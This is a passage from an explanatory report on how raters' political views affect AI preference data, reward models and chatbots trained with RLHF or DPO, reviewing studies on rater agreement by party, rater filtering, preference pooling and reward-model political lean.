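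All these figures are low, and the gaps between groups are small compared with the disagreement within each group. For Democrats, sharing a party raised agreement by about 0.03. On this evidence, offence at political comments is closer to the "noise" row of the worked example than to the strong party divide. Pandita and colleagues ran many significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they advise using the p-values only to compare results.

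Only part of the pattern held in the second dataset, 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan rated by 803 people. Republicans again agreed least with one another (0.185, against 0.283 for Democrats and 0.292 for independents). But here they also agreed least with the other groups, so Democrats' low agreement with other groups may be specific to the cable news comments.

How much independents agree with each other may depend on the task. Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, showed 158 raters pairs of Reddit posts and asked which was more likely to come from a left-leaning or right-leaning author. Raters in the centre agreed least on this task, with an alpha of 0.325, compared with 0.427 on the left and 0.372 on the right. Recognising partisan talk probably takes some familiarity with it, while taking offence does not. Left and right differed from each other more often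 than any other two groups the study compared.

### Predicting the other side

If one group could predict another's ratings accurately, a developer might need fewer raters from the group being predicted. Independents came closest, with agreement between their predictions and the target group's own ratings of 0.183 for Democrats and 0.163 for Republicans. Republicans predicting Democrats scored 0.140, and Democrats predicting Republicans scored 0.127. Both figures are slightly below those for shuffled groups (0.150 and 0.136), so knowing the other party as an opponent did not improve predictions.

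The two papers use the same ratings but disagree about which group predicts worst. Weerasooriya and colleagues say Republicans do, while Pandita and colleagues describe Democrats as the most isolated. The choice of comments may explain the difference. Weerasooriya and colleagues' ranking matches the results for the 1,110 general comments, whereas Pandita and colleagues' ranking includes comments about guns and abortion. On abortion, Republicans predicted independents' majority ratings somewhat better than chance (0.18 on a similar scale), but Democrats did not (−0.04).

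On abortion, Independents and Republicans largely agreed about which comments would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions matched Democrats' actual ratings no better than chance (0.00 and −0.05). A developer who checked only whether the two groups agreed with each other would have wrongly trusted their predictions.

On guns, agreement was close to zero for every pair of groups, even when people rated for themselves. Weerasooriya and colleagues interpret this as considerable disagreement, but if party divided the raters, Democrats should agree more with independents than with Republicans. Careless rating would also produce agreement near zero, and so would groups calling nearly every comment offensive. Measuring agreement within each party on the same comments would help to decide between these explanations.

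### Removing "low-quality" raters

Companies that collect ratings usually want to drop careless raters. Pandita and colleagues tried this with CrowdTruth, a method that scores each rater from 0 to 1, mainly by how much they agree with others, while allowing for ambiguous items. In the cable news data, they removed the 8 Democrats, 9 Republicans and 8 independents who scored below 0.1. Agreement within each group rose, from 0.176 to 0.238 for Democrats, from 0.139 to 0.167 for Republicans and from 0.208 to 0.251 for independents. This was almost inevitable, because the method removes the people who disagree most. Independents still agreed with each other most, and Republicans least.

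In the second dataset, the filter removed 12 of 232 Republicans (about 5%), 3 of 352 Democrats and 2 of 219 independents. This raised agreement among Republicans from 0.185 to 0.307, and they went from the least cohesive group to the most cohesive by this measure.

Those twelve people may have clicked at random, or they may have held a consistent view that few others shared. A quality score based on agreement cannot tell these cases apart, especially when a comment typically has only three raters. A company that screens raters this way could shift the political balance of its pool without asking anyone about politics.

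### How much of the disagreement is political

Offensive comments on political news are a poor guide to ordinary preference data, which covers many kinds of requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. On 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

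The researchers read samples of these disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Vague request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
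| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

None of the ten categories is political, and most of the disagreement came from vague requests or the style of the answers. This is good evidence that party explains little of the disagreement in ordinary preference data. However, the categories describe the answers, not the raters, so they may include some political disagreement under other labels. The example for "one refusal against another" is a question about why Latinos are privileged. One answer said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other rejected the premise. Raters could easily split along party lines over these answers.

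Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models handle disagreement worse than the Bradley-Terry formula implies. Developers often replace individual ratings with a majority vote before training, which removes any sign of disagreement. But even reward models trained on every individual rating favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. A political minority's objections could therefore have almost no effect on the reward.

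How often politics comes up depends heavily on what raters are told to discuss. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

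Under the controversy instruction, people tended to discuss abortion, gender and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Under the values instruction, they tended to discuss relationships, job searches and religion, and with no guidance, popular culture, recipes and travel. Climate change was the only topic not significantly linked to any of the three instructions. Because these quotas fixed the mix of conversations, the amount of politics in PRISM can't be used to estimate how much arises naturally, but the unguided conversations suggest that it is modest.

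The topic also changed which models people preferred. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in the controversial conversations but not in the unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. A dataset made up mostly of conversations about recipes may therefore be a poor guide to which answers people want on abortion.

In a larger and more recent study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models on topics of their own choice. Health was the most common topic, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sport, technology, cooking and the creative arts. Politics was not among these five, so it made up no more than about 7.5% of conversations.

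A model's rank within a political group differed from its overall rank by an average of 1.5 places, compared with 2.8 for age groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, a company that supplies raters and has an interest in showing that the choice of raters matters, though their result makes politics look less important than age. Most of the conversations were not about politics, so the result doesn't measure how far Democrats and Republicans disagree about political answers.

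Political comparisons could matter even if they make up a small share of a dataset. If 2% of a dataset the size of HelpSteer2 were political, those pairs, about 240 of them, might influence a chatbot's answers about guns more than the other 11,760.

### Who the raters are

Several studies have recorded the politics of people on Mechanical Turk, and all found more on the left than on the right. When Weerasooriya and colleagues ran a pilot with no political quotas, their 117 raters were 66% Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. The raters in Shen and Rosé's experiment were 56% left, 27% right and 16% centre. Sap and colleagues screened people to make their sample politically diverse, but the majority were still liberal. They also note that some creators of hate-speech datasets deliberately chose liberal raters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment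 Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), which did not use Mechanical Turk, reports that about 19% of its 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany called themselves conservative or rather conservative.

The political balance of a rater pool matters most on questions that divide the parties, however few those are. Suppose 90% of Democrats, 10% of Republicans and half of independents prefer answer A. In a pool like the Mechanical Turk pilot, 67% of raters would choose A, and with the penalty β at 0.25, a chatbot that initially gave A half the time would end up giving it about 95% of the time. If the disagreement were only noise, with every group split evenly, the same pool would leave the chatbot giving A half the time.

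Mechanical Turk users may differ from the professionals whom AI companies hire through contractors, and public data rarely allow outsiders to check. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the datasets open to researchers usually contain the request, the competing answers and the choice, but not always a code that identifies the rater. Detailed records of who received which task are often missing too. Even PRISM, which has unusually full profiles of its raters, does not include party among its standard background questions.

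The collection that Petrova and colleagues released records raters' party affiliation. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) counts 3,740 votes from Democrats, 2,998 from Republicans and 2,826 from independents in the part it analysed. Prolific recruited raters by political group, so these numbers reflect recruitment quotas rather than the usual make-up of a rating workforce.

Comparing agreement within and between parties requires knowing each rater's judgements and politics. The original releases of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 included only combined judgements, and Zhang and colleagues needed help from the datasets' creators to release the individual ones.

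## Models trained on liberal and on conservative ratings

Raters' disagreements can affect a chatbot only if training passes them on. Researchers can test this directly by training one copy of a model on liberals' ratings and another on conservatives', then comparing the two. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, with 1,095 raters from the United States and Germany.

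### Ratings of answers about gender

The researchers took prompts about gender from collections used to test models for bias and harmful output. One was a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The researchers generated answers with Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small open model without safety filtering. They gave it no special instructions for some answers, and for others they instructed it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality.

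Each rater judged five answers for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness and sensitivity, using a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions, and sensitivity meant being thoughtful, encouraging and open.

Ali and colleagues then compared conservatives with liberals, adjusting for country, gender, age and ethnicity:

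| Quality | Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating, divided by liberals' | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.279 | 0.006 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.271 | 0.010 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.039 | 0.670 |
| Helpfulness | 1.004 | 0.967 |
| Toxicity | 0.941 | 0.497 |

Politics predicted ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness, but not of the other three qualities. Ali and colleagues attach a figure of 27.9% to emotional awareness in the abstract of the published version, but to sensitivity in the body. The regression results support the body, although the two effects are almost the same size. The figure refers to how much higher the odds were for conservatives, not how much higher their scores were. For example, if 40% of liberals agreed that an answer was sensitive, 27.9% higher odds would mean that about 46% of otherwise similar conservatives agreed.

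The evidence for these two differences is not very strong. The regressions contain 70 comparisons between groups, of which three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Seven passed, and the two political ones had the highest p-values. The two differences may also reflect a single tendency, since the same people rated two rather similar qualities.

The lack of a difference on toxicity is more surprising, because Sap and colleagues found that conservatives took less offence at posts expressing prejudice against Black people. The results may differ because the subject was different here, or because about half the raters were German. Opposite reactions may also have cancelled out. If liberals found the "Republican" answers more toxic and conservatives found the "equality" answers more toxic, the two groups could give the same average ratings while disagreeing about most of the answers.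 The regression would not detect this, since it estimated one political effect across all the answers.

### Training on each side's ratings

Ali and colleagues used seven "uncensored" open models, which refuse few requests, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used DPO to train one copy of each model on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and another on an equal number from conservatives. Both datasets were small, with at most 1,040 ratings each, because only 208 raters called themselves conservative or rather conservative and each rated five answers.

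GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then scored each new answer 1 if it judged the answer emotionally aware and 0 if not. The models trained on liberal ratings scored 0.049 higher on average than those trained on conservative ratings (p = 0.010), so about five more of their answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. That gap is more than half the 0.083 increase produced by training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness, and it is close to the 0.046 gap between models trained on White and on Black raters' judgements.

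The direction of the result seems odd at first. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. However, DPO learns from which of two answers a rater scored higher, so general leniency has no effect. If conservatives had added one point to every answer, they would still have preferred the same answers. The gap between the models must therefore come from something else in the ratings, and there are several candidates:

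- Liberals and conservatives may have had different ideas of what emotional awareness is, and each model learned its own side's idea. This is the interpretation that matters most for the loop.
- Conservatives' ratings may have been less consistent, which would have given their models a weaker signal to learn from. On toxicity, agreement among conservatives was somewhat lower than among liberals (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, against 0.39).
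- GPT-4o-mini's judgements may have been closer to liberals' idea of emotional awareness. It agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers. Random errors by the judge would tend to hide a difference between the models, but a consistent lean could create one.
- The two sets of raters may have differed in gender, country or ethnicity. The researchers matched the number of ratings, which does not balance these other traits.

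General damage from training is a less likely explanation, because the liberal-trained copy did better on a test of general knowledge for four of the seven models and the conservative-trained copy did better for the other three. Two of the models scored about 24% before this training, no better than guessing on a test with four options per question, so they may not be a good guide to larger chatbots.

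Ali and colleagues also checked whether the political difference extended to toxicity, which the training had not targeted. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness lowered toxicity by roughly 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the toxicity scores of the liberal-trained and conservative-trained models did not detectably differ (p = 0.500).

This is direct evidence that ratings from different political groups can produce different models. It is much weaker evidence about partisan framing, because a model that is slightly better at acknowledging a user's feelings has not necessarily become more left-wing. All the ratings concerned answers about gender, and the researchers did not measure partisan framing by, for example, asking the trained models to summarise a tax bill or describe a party.

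### Training on each party's opinions

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured political opinions directly. They started with Pew survey questions, for which Democrats' and Republicans' answers are known. A language model rewrote each question as something a user might ask a chatbot, then wrote replies arguing for each of the answer options.

The researchers turned these replies into preference data for each party. The preferred reply argued for the party's most common survey answer, and the rejected reply argued for a different answer. They made 30 pairs for each of 939 questions on which the parties' most common answers differed, or 28,170 pairs per party. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using DPO and other methods, then tested them on about 265 other questions.

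Training the models on one party's answers brought them closer to that party. The original models already matched Democrats' most common answers more often than Republicans'. Although the amount of data from each party was equal, training on Democrats' answers produced a larger gain, so the gap between the parties roughly doubled. The same ordering appeared in all four models. The reason is unclear, though earlier training may have made Democratic positions easier to strengthen.

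Zhao and colleagues ran the same experiment for groups defined by gender, education, income and marital status, then looked at the questions on which groups' most common answers differed. On average, DPO raised the models' match with their own group from 29% to 41%, while their match with other groups fell from 29% to 28%. If training had only taught the models to pick popular answers, both figures should have risen. The gap was widest for the two parties.

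These preference data were much more partisan than ordinary ratings. If 55% of Republicans chose one answer to a question, all 30 pairs for that question favored that answer, and the 45% who disagreed had no influence. The replies also argued openly for a position, whereas a rater usually compares two answers that differ in length, accuracy and tone as well. The experiment shows that models readily learn a party's positions from preference data that consistently favor those positions, but not how often real ratings are that consistent.

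### Ratings of everyday conversations

Most preference data are not about politics, so it would matter if raters' political views could reach a model through their ratings of recipes and travel tips. A small experiment posted on an online forum tested a version of this idea with the PRISM dataset. It compared countries because PRISM has no standard record of raters' party. The experimenters took about 600 preference pairs per country from raters in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, using only unguided conversations, and trained a separate copy of a very small model (half a billion parameters) on each country's pairs.

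They then gave the four models questions from international opinion surveys. If the models had learned national opinions from the everyday conversations, each model's answers should have been most similar to those of its own country. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models scored about 0.02 higher with their own country's answers than with other countries' answers. The Mexican and Chilean models scored 0.016 and 0.033 lower with their own. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

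The two models differed slightly in style on neutral tasks. For instance, the American model used more colons and the British one more question marks. But a classifier that used 22 features of style to tell their texts apart was right only 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

This result gives little reason to expect a strong effect, but it does not rule one out. A larger model trained on far more pairs might learn patterns that this one missed. Country is also a poor substitute for party, because American raters include both Democrats and Republicans, whose influences could cancel out.

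Training a model on a narrow topic can change its political answers without moving them toward the politics that people associate with the training data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using fewer than 100 examples for each. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

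Both copies' political answers moved away from the original model's, but usually in similar ways. For example, both supported gun rights more than the original did, and both supported abortion. When Terry asked them to explain their more extreme answers, their explanations were sometimes incoherent or self-contradictory. Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught them to express opinions, or may have damaged them.

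The coastal copy shows that much of the change in the Southern copy came from the training procedure. A researcher who compared only the Southern copy with the original might have concluded that a taste for Southern teams caused the change in political views. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing two copies trained in the same way on different groups' ratings, as Ali and colleagues did.

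### Keeping or discarding disagreement

Developers usually pool their raters' judgements instead of training a chatbot for each political group, so they have to decide what to do when raters disagree. Ali and colleagues tested five methods on everyone's toxicity ratings. The figures below are reductions in toxicity compared with the same models before training, as judged by GPT-4o-mini on a scale from 0 to 1:

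| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | 0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's judgement | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should treat disagreement between raters as useful information, not noise.

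That is plausible, but the methods also used different amounts of data. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating gave the models roughly three times as many judgements as a majority vote did. Requiring full consensus discarded most of the dataset, because raters gave differing scores to about 85% of the answers. The poor result from full consensus may therefore have little to do with the value of disagreement.

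Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative, since both produce one rating per answer. Averaging did much better. Three raters using a five-point scale often have no majority, and the researchers broke those ties at random. Majority voting would then often amount to using one rater's judgement, which may be why majority voting and using a single rater had similar results. An average also preserves some of a minority's objection. If two raters strongly disagree that an answer is toxic and a third strongly agrees, the majority vote is 1 out of 5, while the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2.

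These results do not show which method best protects a political minority, because the researchers measured the reduction in toxicity and did not check whether the methods preserved each group's views. Keeping every rating still pooled the groups' ratings, and it gave liberals more influence than conservatives because about 54% of the raters called themselves liberal or rather liberal.

### How pooling can magnify a small majority

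An illustration with invented numbers shows what pooling can do even if a developer keeps every rating and the reward model fits them perfectly. Suppose that 60% of raters are liberals and 40% are conservatives. On one political question, liberals prefer answer A to answer B nine times in ten, and conservatives prefer A two times in ten. The share of all ratings that favour A is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

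Running the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse gives the score gap that fits a 62% preference, which is the logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49

With penalty strength β, training then changes the chatbot's odds of choosing A as follows:

final odds of A = starting odds of A × exp(0.49 / β)

If the chatbot starts out equally likely to choose either answer and β is 0.1, its final odds of choosing A are exp(4.9), or about 134 to 1. It chooses A about 99% of the time, although 38% of the ratings favoured B. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, describes penalties of 0.1 or less as standard, so a penalty of 0.1 is not unusually weak. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, however, so a developer who doubled every score would also have to double β to get the same result.

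With even starting odds, the formula amounts to raising the raters' odds to the power of 1/β. When β is 0.1, this means the tenth power, which turns a modest majority into near-certainty. The table applies this to three different pools of raters whose opinions stay the same:

| Liberals in the pool | Ratings favouring A | Chatbot chooses A (β = 1) | Chatbot chooses A (β = 0.25) | Chatbot chooses A (β = 0.1) |
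|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| 40% | 48% | 48% | 42% | 31% |

Reversing the sizes of the two groups lowers the share of ratings favouring A by 14 percentage points, from 62% to 48%, even though no rater has changed their mind. With β at 0.1, the chatbot's rate of choosing A falls by 68 points, from 99% to 31%. A company that switched rater suppliers could therefore cause a large political change in its chatbot without intending to. The effect is largest when the pooled ratings are close to an even split.

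Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this problem "preference collapse", in which training virtually disregards a minority's preferences. In their simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. With no penalty, the chatbot that earns the highest average reward always gives the majority's answer. The reward model already reflects the close split correctly, so better data about the raters would not solve the problem.

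One proposed method replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the chatbot's answers match the split in the reward model. In tests on two small models, a practical version of this method reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. In the illustration above, a chatbot that matched the split perfectly would choose A 62% of the time. The larger group of raters would still have more influence, but training would no longer magnify that influence.

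Developers may stop real training before the chatbot reaches the optimum, which would make the effect weaker than in the illustration. But Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favour one answer too strongly when raters disagree, which would widen the gap between scores and strengthen the effect.

A chatbot also chooses among a huge number of possible answers, so the rare high-scoring answers that Shapira and colleagues describe could reverse the result. Suppose every answer that takes side A scores 0.49. Most answers that take side B score 0, but one in a hundred is so well written that it scores 1.2. Side A has a much higher average. Yet if β is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to take either side, it would end up taking side B about 92% of the time, almost always with one of those rare answers.

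The starting model's odds of giving one answer rather than another may matter most. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers from two small models and found that the starting model often strongly favoured one answer in a pair, with relative probabilities close to 0% and 100%. They suspect this is partly because the answers differed in length, since a longer answer has more tokens, which makes its exact wording less probable. The reward models' preferences were spread more evenly.

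A strong initial preference can survive training that favours the other answer. In the illustration with 60% liberals and β at 0.1, a chatbot that initially chose A 1% of the time would choose it about 57% of the time after training, not 99%. If it initially chose A only 0.1% of the time, it would reach about 12%, so B would remain its usual answer even though most ratings favoured A. If it never chose A before training, it would never choose A afterwards, whatever the scores.

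## Reward models that favour left-leaning statements

A reward model learns from raters' judgments and is used to train a chatbot, so its scores might reflect the raters' politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for a political lean in reward models by comparing their scores for left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

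The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to generate the 13,855 pairs of statements, which they named TwinViews-13k. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents" and the right-leaning one is "Paid family leave should be voluntary and determined by employers".

Two of the researchers read random samples of the statements and found none assigned to the wrong political side. They also had a small Google model classify every statement. On average, it gave left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal and right-leaning statements a 65% probability of being conservative, so the right-leaning statements may be less typical of their side.

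The pairs also differ in tone. The paper mentions an instruction to keep the two statements similar in style and length, but the prompt in its appendix does not include it. In the nine sample pairs, every left-leaning statement supports something, such as a right, a reform or an investment, while most of the right-leaning ones oppose something, such as clean energy subsidies or a universal basic income. A reward model that had learned to favour friendly, constructive answers might prefer the left-leaning statements for that reason alone.

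Fulay and colleagues first tested three publicly available reward models, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects, that other developers had trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average than right-leaning ones. The gap increased with model size, although the three models also differed in their training data and methods.

The raters' opinions could have caused this lean, so the researchers trained their own reward models on facts to see whether a lean would appear without those opinions.

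### Training on facts alone

The training data came from four datasets. FEVER has claims based on Wikipedia, SciQ has school science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that often lead people or models into common errors. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth, a set of 4,000 simple true and false statements. Each training pair marked a true statement as preferred over a false one. For example, one SciQ pair has the true statement that the ozone layer protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation and the false statement that it protects the earth from pollution.

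The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, on each dataset, for a total of 12 combinations. In 11 of them, the reward model gave left-leaning statements a higher average score than right-leaning ones, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The 11-out-of-12 result is less conclusive than it sounds, because all the models came from the Pythia family and scored the same TwinViews statements. Training each combination five times reduces the risk that the result is due to chance variation in training, but the result could still be specific to Pythia or TwinViews.

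The results also varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated a baseline gap between right-leaning and left-leaning statements, plus an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives these gaps for some of the topics, with negative numbers where left-leaning statements scored higher:

| Topic | Reward models trained on preference data | Reward models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
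| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns come from different models with different score scales, so scores are comparable only within a column. Taxation is the only topic here on which both kinds of model favoured the right, though the fact-trained models also did so on the death penalty.

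Fulay and colleagues list climate among the topics with an especially strong left lean, but only the models trained on preference data show this. In the models trained on facts, the adjustment for climate was too small to distinguish from zero, and the left lean was largest on labour unions.

Most of the gaps in the fact-trained models are small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap on unions implies that 56% of raters would prefer the left-leaning statement. But training can magnify small gaps. With the penalty β at 0.1, a chatbot that was equally likely to give either statement before training would give the left-leaning one about 91% of the time afterwards.

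### Political content and style

The researchers tested two explanations for the lean in the fact-trained models. The first was that some of the "facts" were political. They searched the datasets for political keywords and read the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA had some political content, as did less than 1% of each of the other datasets. SciQ had 35 items about the environment, including an item about human actions being the main cause of recent global warming. The researchers removed the political items before the training runs that produced the 11-out-of-12 result, so explicit political content is unlikely to have caused the lean.

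The second explanation was style. Of the ten false FEVER statements printed as samples, seven contain "only", "not", "refused" or "incapable", and none of the true ones does. A reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing such words instead of recognising falsehoods. If right-leaning statements used these words more often, the model would score them lower because of their wording.

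To test whether style explained the political lean, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only single words and runs of two or three words. If style were responsible, this classifier should lean the same way as the reward models. It did on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, the classifier's lean had no clear relationship to that of the reward models.

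This test makes crude word patterns an unlikely general explanation, but it could not detect a difference in overall tone, and it covered only the fact-trained models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models trained on preference data often rely on superficial features more than the human judgements in that data justify. If raters slightly preferred a constructive tone, the three publicly available models could therefore have learned a stronger preference for it.

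A useful control would be to train Pythia on the same pairs with the "true" and "false" labels assigned at random. If those reward models also leaned left, their lean could not come from learning to recognise truth. The paper reports no such control and does not establish the cause.

### Does accuracy lean left?

The result has encouraged the argument that, because the evidence favours the left's position on some issues, a model that learns to prefer true statements will learn to prefer some left-wing ones. Hagendorff (2025) goes further in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, arguing that any system trained to be honest and harmless must lean left.

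Hagendorff's argument about honesty rests on examples such as climate change and vaccines, where rejection of the scientific consensus is more common on the far right. A model that corrects false claims on these topics will contradict the right more often. This is a good explanation for a left lean on factual questions, and Hagendorff cites an experiment by Fulay and colleagues in support.

However, the experimental results fit the argument poorly. If recognising truth caused the lean, the fact-trained models should show an unusually strong lean on climate, and they don't. The largest lean was on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about how to balance the interests of workers, employers and customers. Facts about the ozone layer, for example, can't settle that disagreement. Recognising truth also doesn't obviously explain why training on facts produced a preference for the death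 penalty.

The weak result on climate does not refute the argument, because the researchers had removed climate items from the training data. A statement about climate policy can also be a value judgement even if warming is a fact. The models trained on preference data did lean strongly left on climate, perhaps because raters had rewarded scientifically accurate answers, but they leaned just as strongly left on animal rights, which is mostly a moral question.

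News outlets provide better evidence that accuracy can look like political bias. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) measured how favourably chatbots responded to different outlets. The chatbots gave right-leaning outlets less praise, but when the analysis included both trustworthiness and ideology, trustworthiness had the larger effect for every model except Mixtral. The most extreme outlets on both sides had low trustworthiness ratings, and the sample contained more outlets far to the right (23) than far to the left (19). A newspaper's reliability is a natural reason to prefer it, but this reasoning does not extend to preferring one side's values.

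Hagendorff argues that chatbots lean left because developers train them to avoid harm and treat people fairly, which are priorities that liberals stress, without comparable instructions to respect loyalty, authority or sanctity. Hagendorff accepts that a "right-wing alignment" could emphasise those values. If so, the lean follows from the developers' choices and is not inevitable.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model in which they could change such a choice directly. They turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into a list of behaviours, such as overstating certainty, arguing for liberal positions and arguing for conservative ones. A language model scored each answer on 89 of these behaviours, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. They raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight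 on liberal argument by the same amount, and kept the other weights the same. They then trained a chatbot to imitate the candidate answer with the highest reward for each question.

They did this with three open models from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, using 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics. All three moved right as the conservative weight increased, even on topics left out of training. Depending on the weight, the Google and Alibaba models leaned at least as far left or right as the most extreme of a set of existing models.

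When the chatbots moved right, their harmfulness and their scores on a general knowledge test stayed fairly stable. If honesty and harmlessness required a left lean, the chatbots should have become less accurate or more harmful. Political lean was not completely independent of helpfulness, since rewarding helpfulness more strongly moved some models to the left. A general knowledge test also doesn't measure whether the chatbots' political answers remained accurate. Still, the results are considerable evidence that a left lean is not inevitable, and they directly demonstrate that changing the reward alone can shift a chatbot's politics.

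### Comparing reward models with survey respondents

Elle used opinion surveys instead of paired statements and got a result that seems to point the other way. The seven reward models in this study best matched the opinions of less educated people from the American South, a group one would not expect a left-leaning model to resemble. People with more extreme ideologies were among the worst matched.

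The main test used 493 questions from Pew's surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle had each reward model score every answer option separately, then used the softmax function to turn each question's scores into percentages, as if the reward model were a population of respondents. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Elle compared the percentages with each group's real answers, using the same Wasserstein distance as Törnberg and Schimmel. Agreement ranges from 0, the greatest possible distance, to 1, a perfect match.

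The reward models differed widely in how well they matched people overall, but tended to rank the groups in a similar order. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67 across all groups. It was 0.83 for political parties and 0.91 for income groups, but only 0.42 for levels of education and 0.45 for regions. The finding about less educated Southerners therefore depends on education and region, where the models' rankings agreed less.

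Differences between reward models cannot fully explain the conflict with Fulay and colleagues, because both studies tested UltraRM, the largest of the three publicly available models in the earlier experiment. But the paired statements show only which side gets the higher score, while the survey comparison also depends on how strongly the reward model prefers one answer and how divided each group is.

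In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave survey questions to 43 language models and found that many tended to pick whichever answer was labelled "A". After the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the base models chose almost evenly among the options, whatever the question. Models with later training varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to those of the American population.

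A model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to resemble any group whose members disagree with each other. In the Pew surveys that Elle used, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that people with low incomes and political moderates gave the most evenly spread answers within their categories. Elle's reward models also matched people with low incomes well and ideological extremes badly.

An invented example shows how one reward model could produce both results. Suppose a question has four answers, from most liberal to most conservative. One reward model scores all four equally. Another mildly prefers liberal answers, so that its scores convert to 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%. Their matches with three groups would be:

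| Group | The group's answers, from most liberal to most conservative | Match with the neutral model | Match with the mildly liberal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly liberal | 70%, 20%, 7%, 3% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Mostly conservative | 3%, 7%, 20%, 70% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Divided | 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 0.95 | 0.98 |

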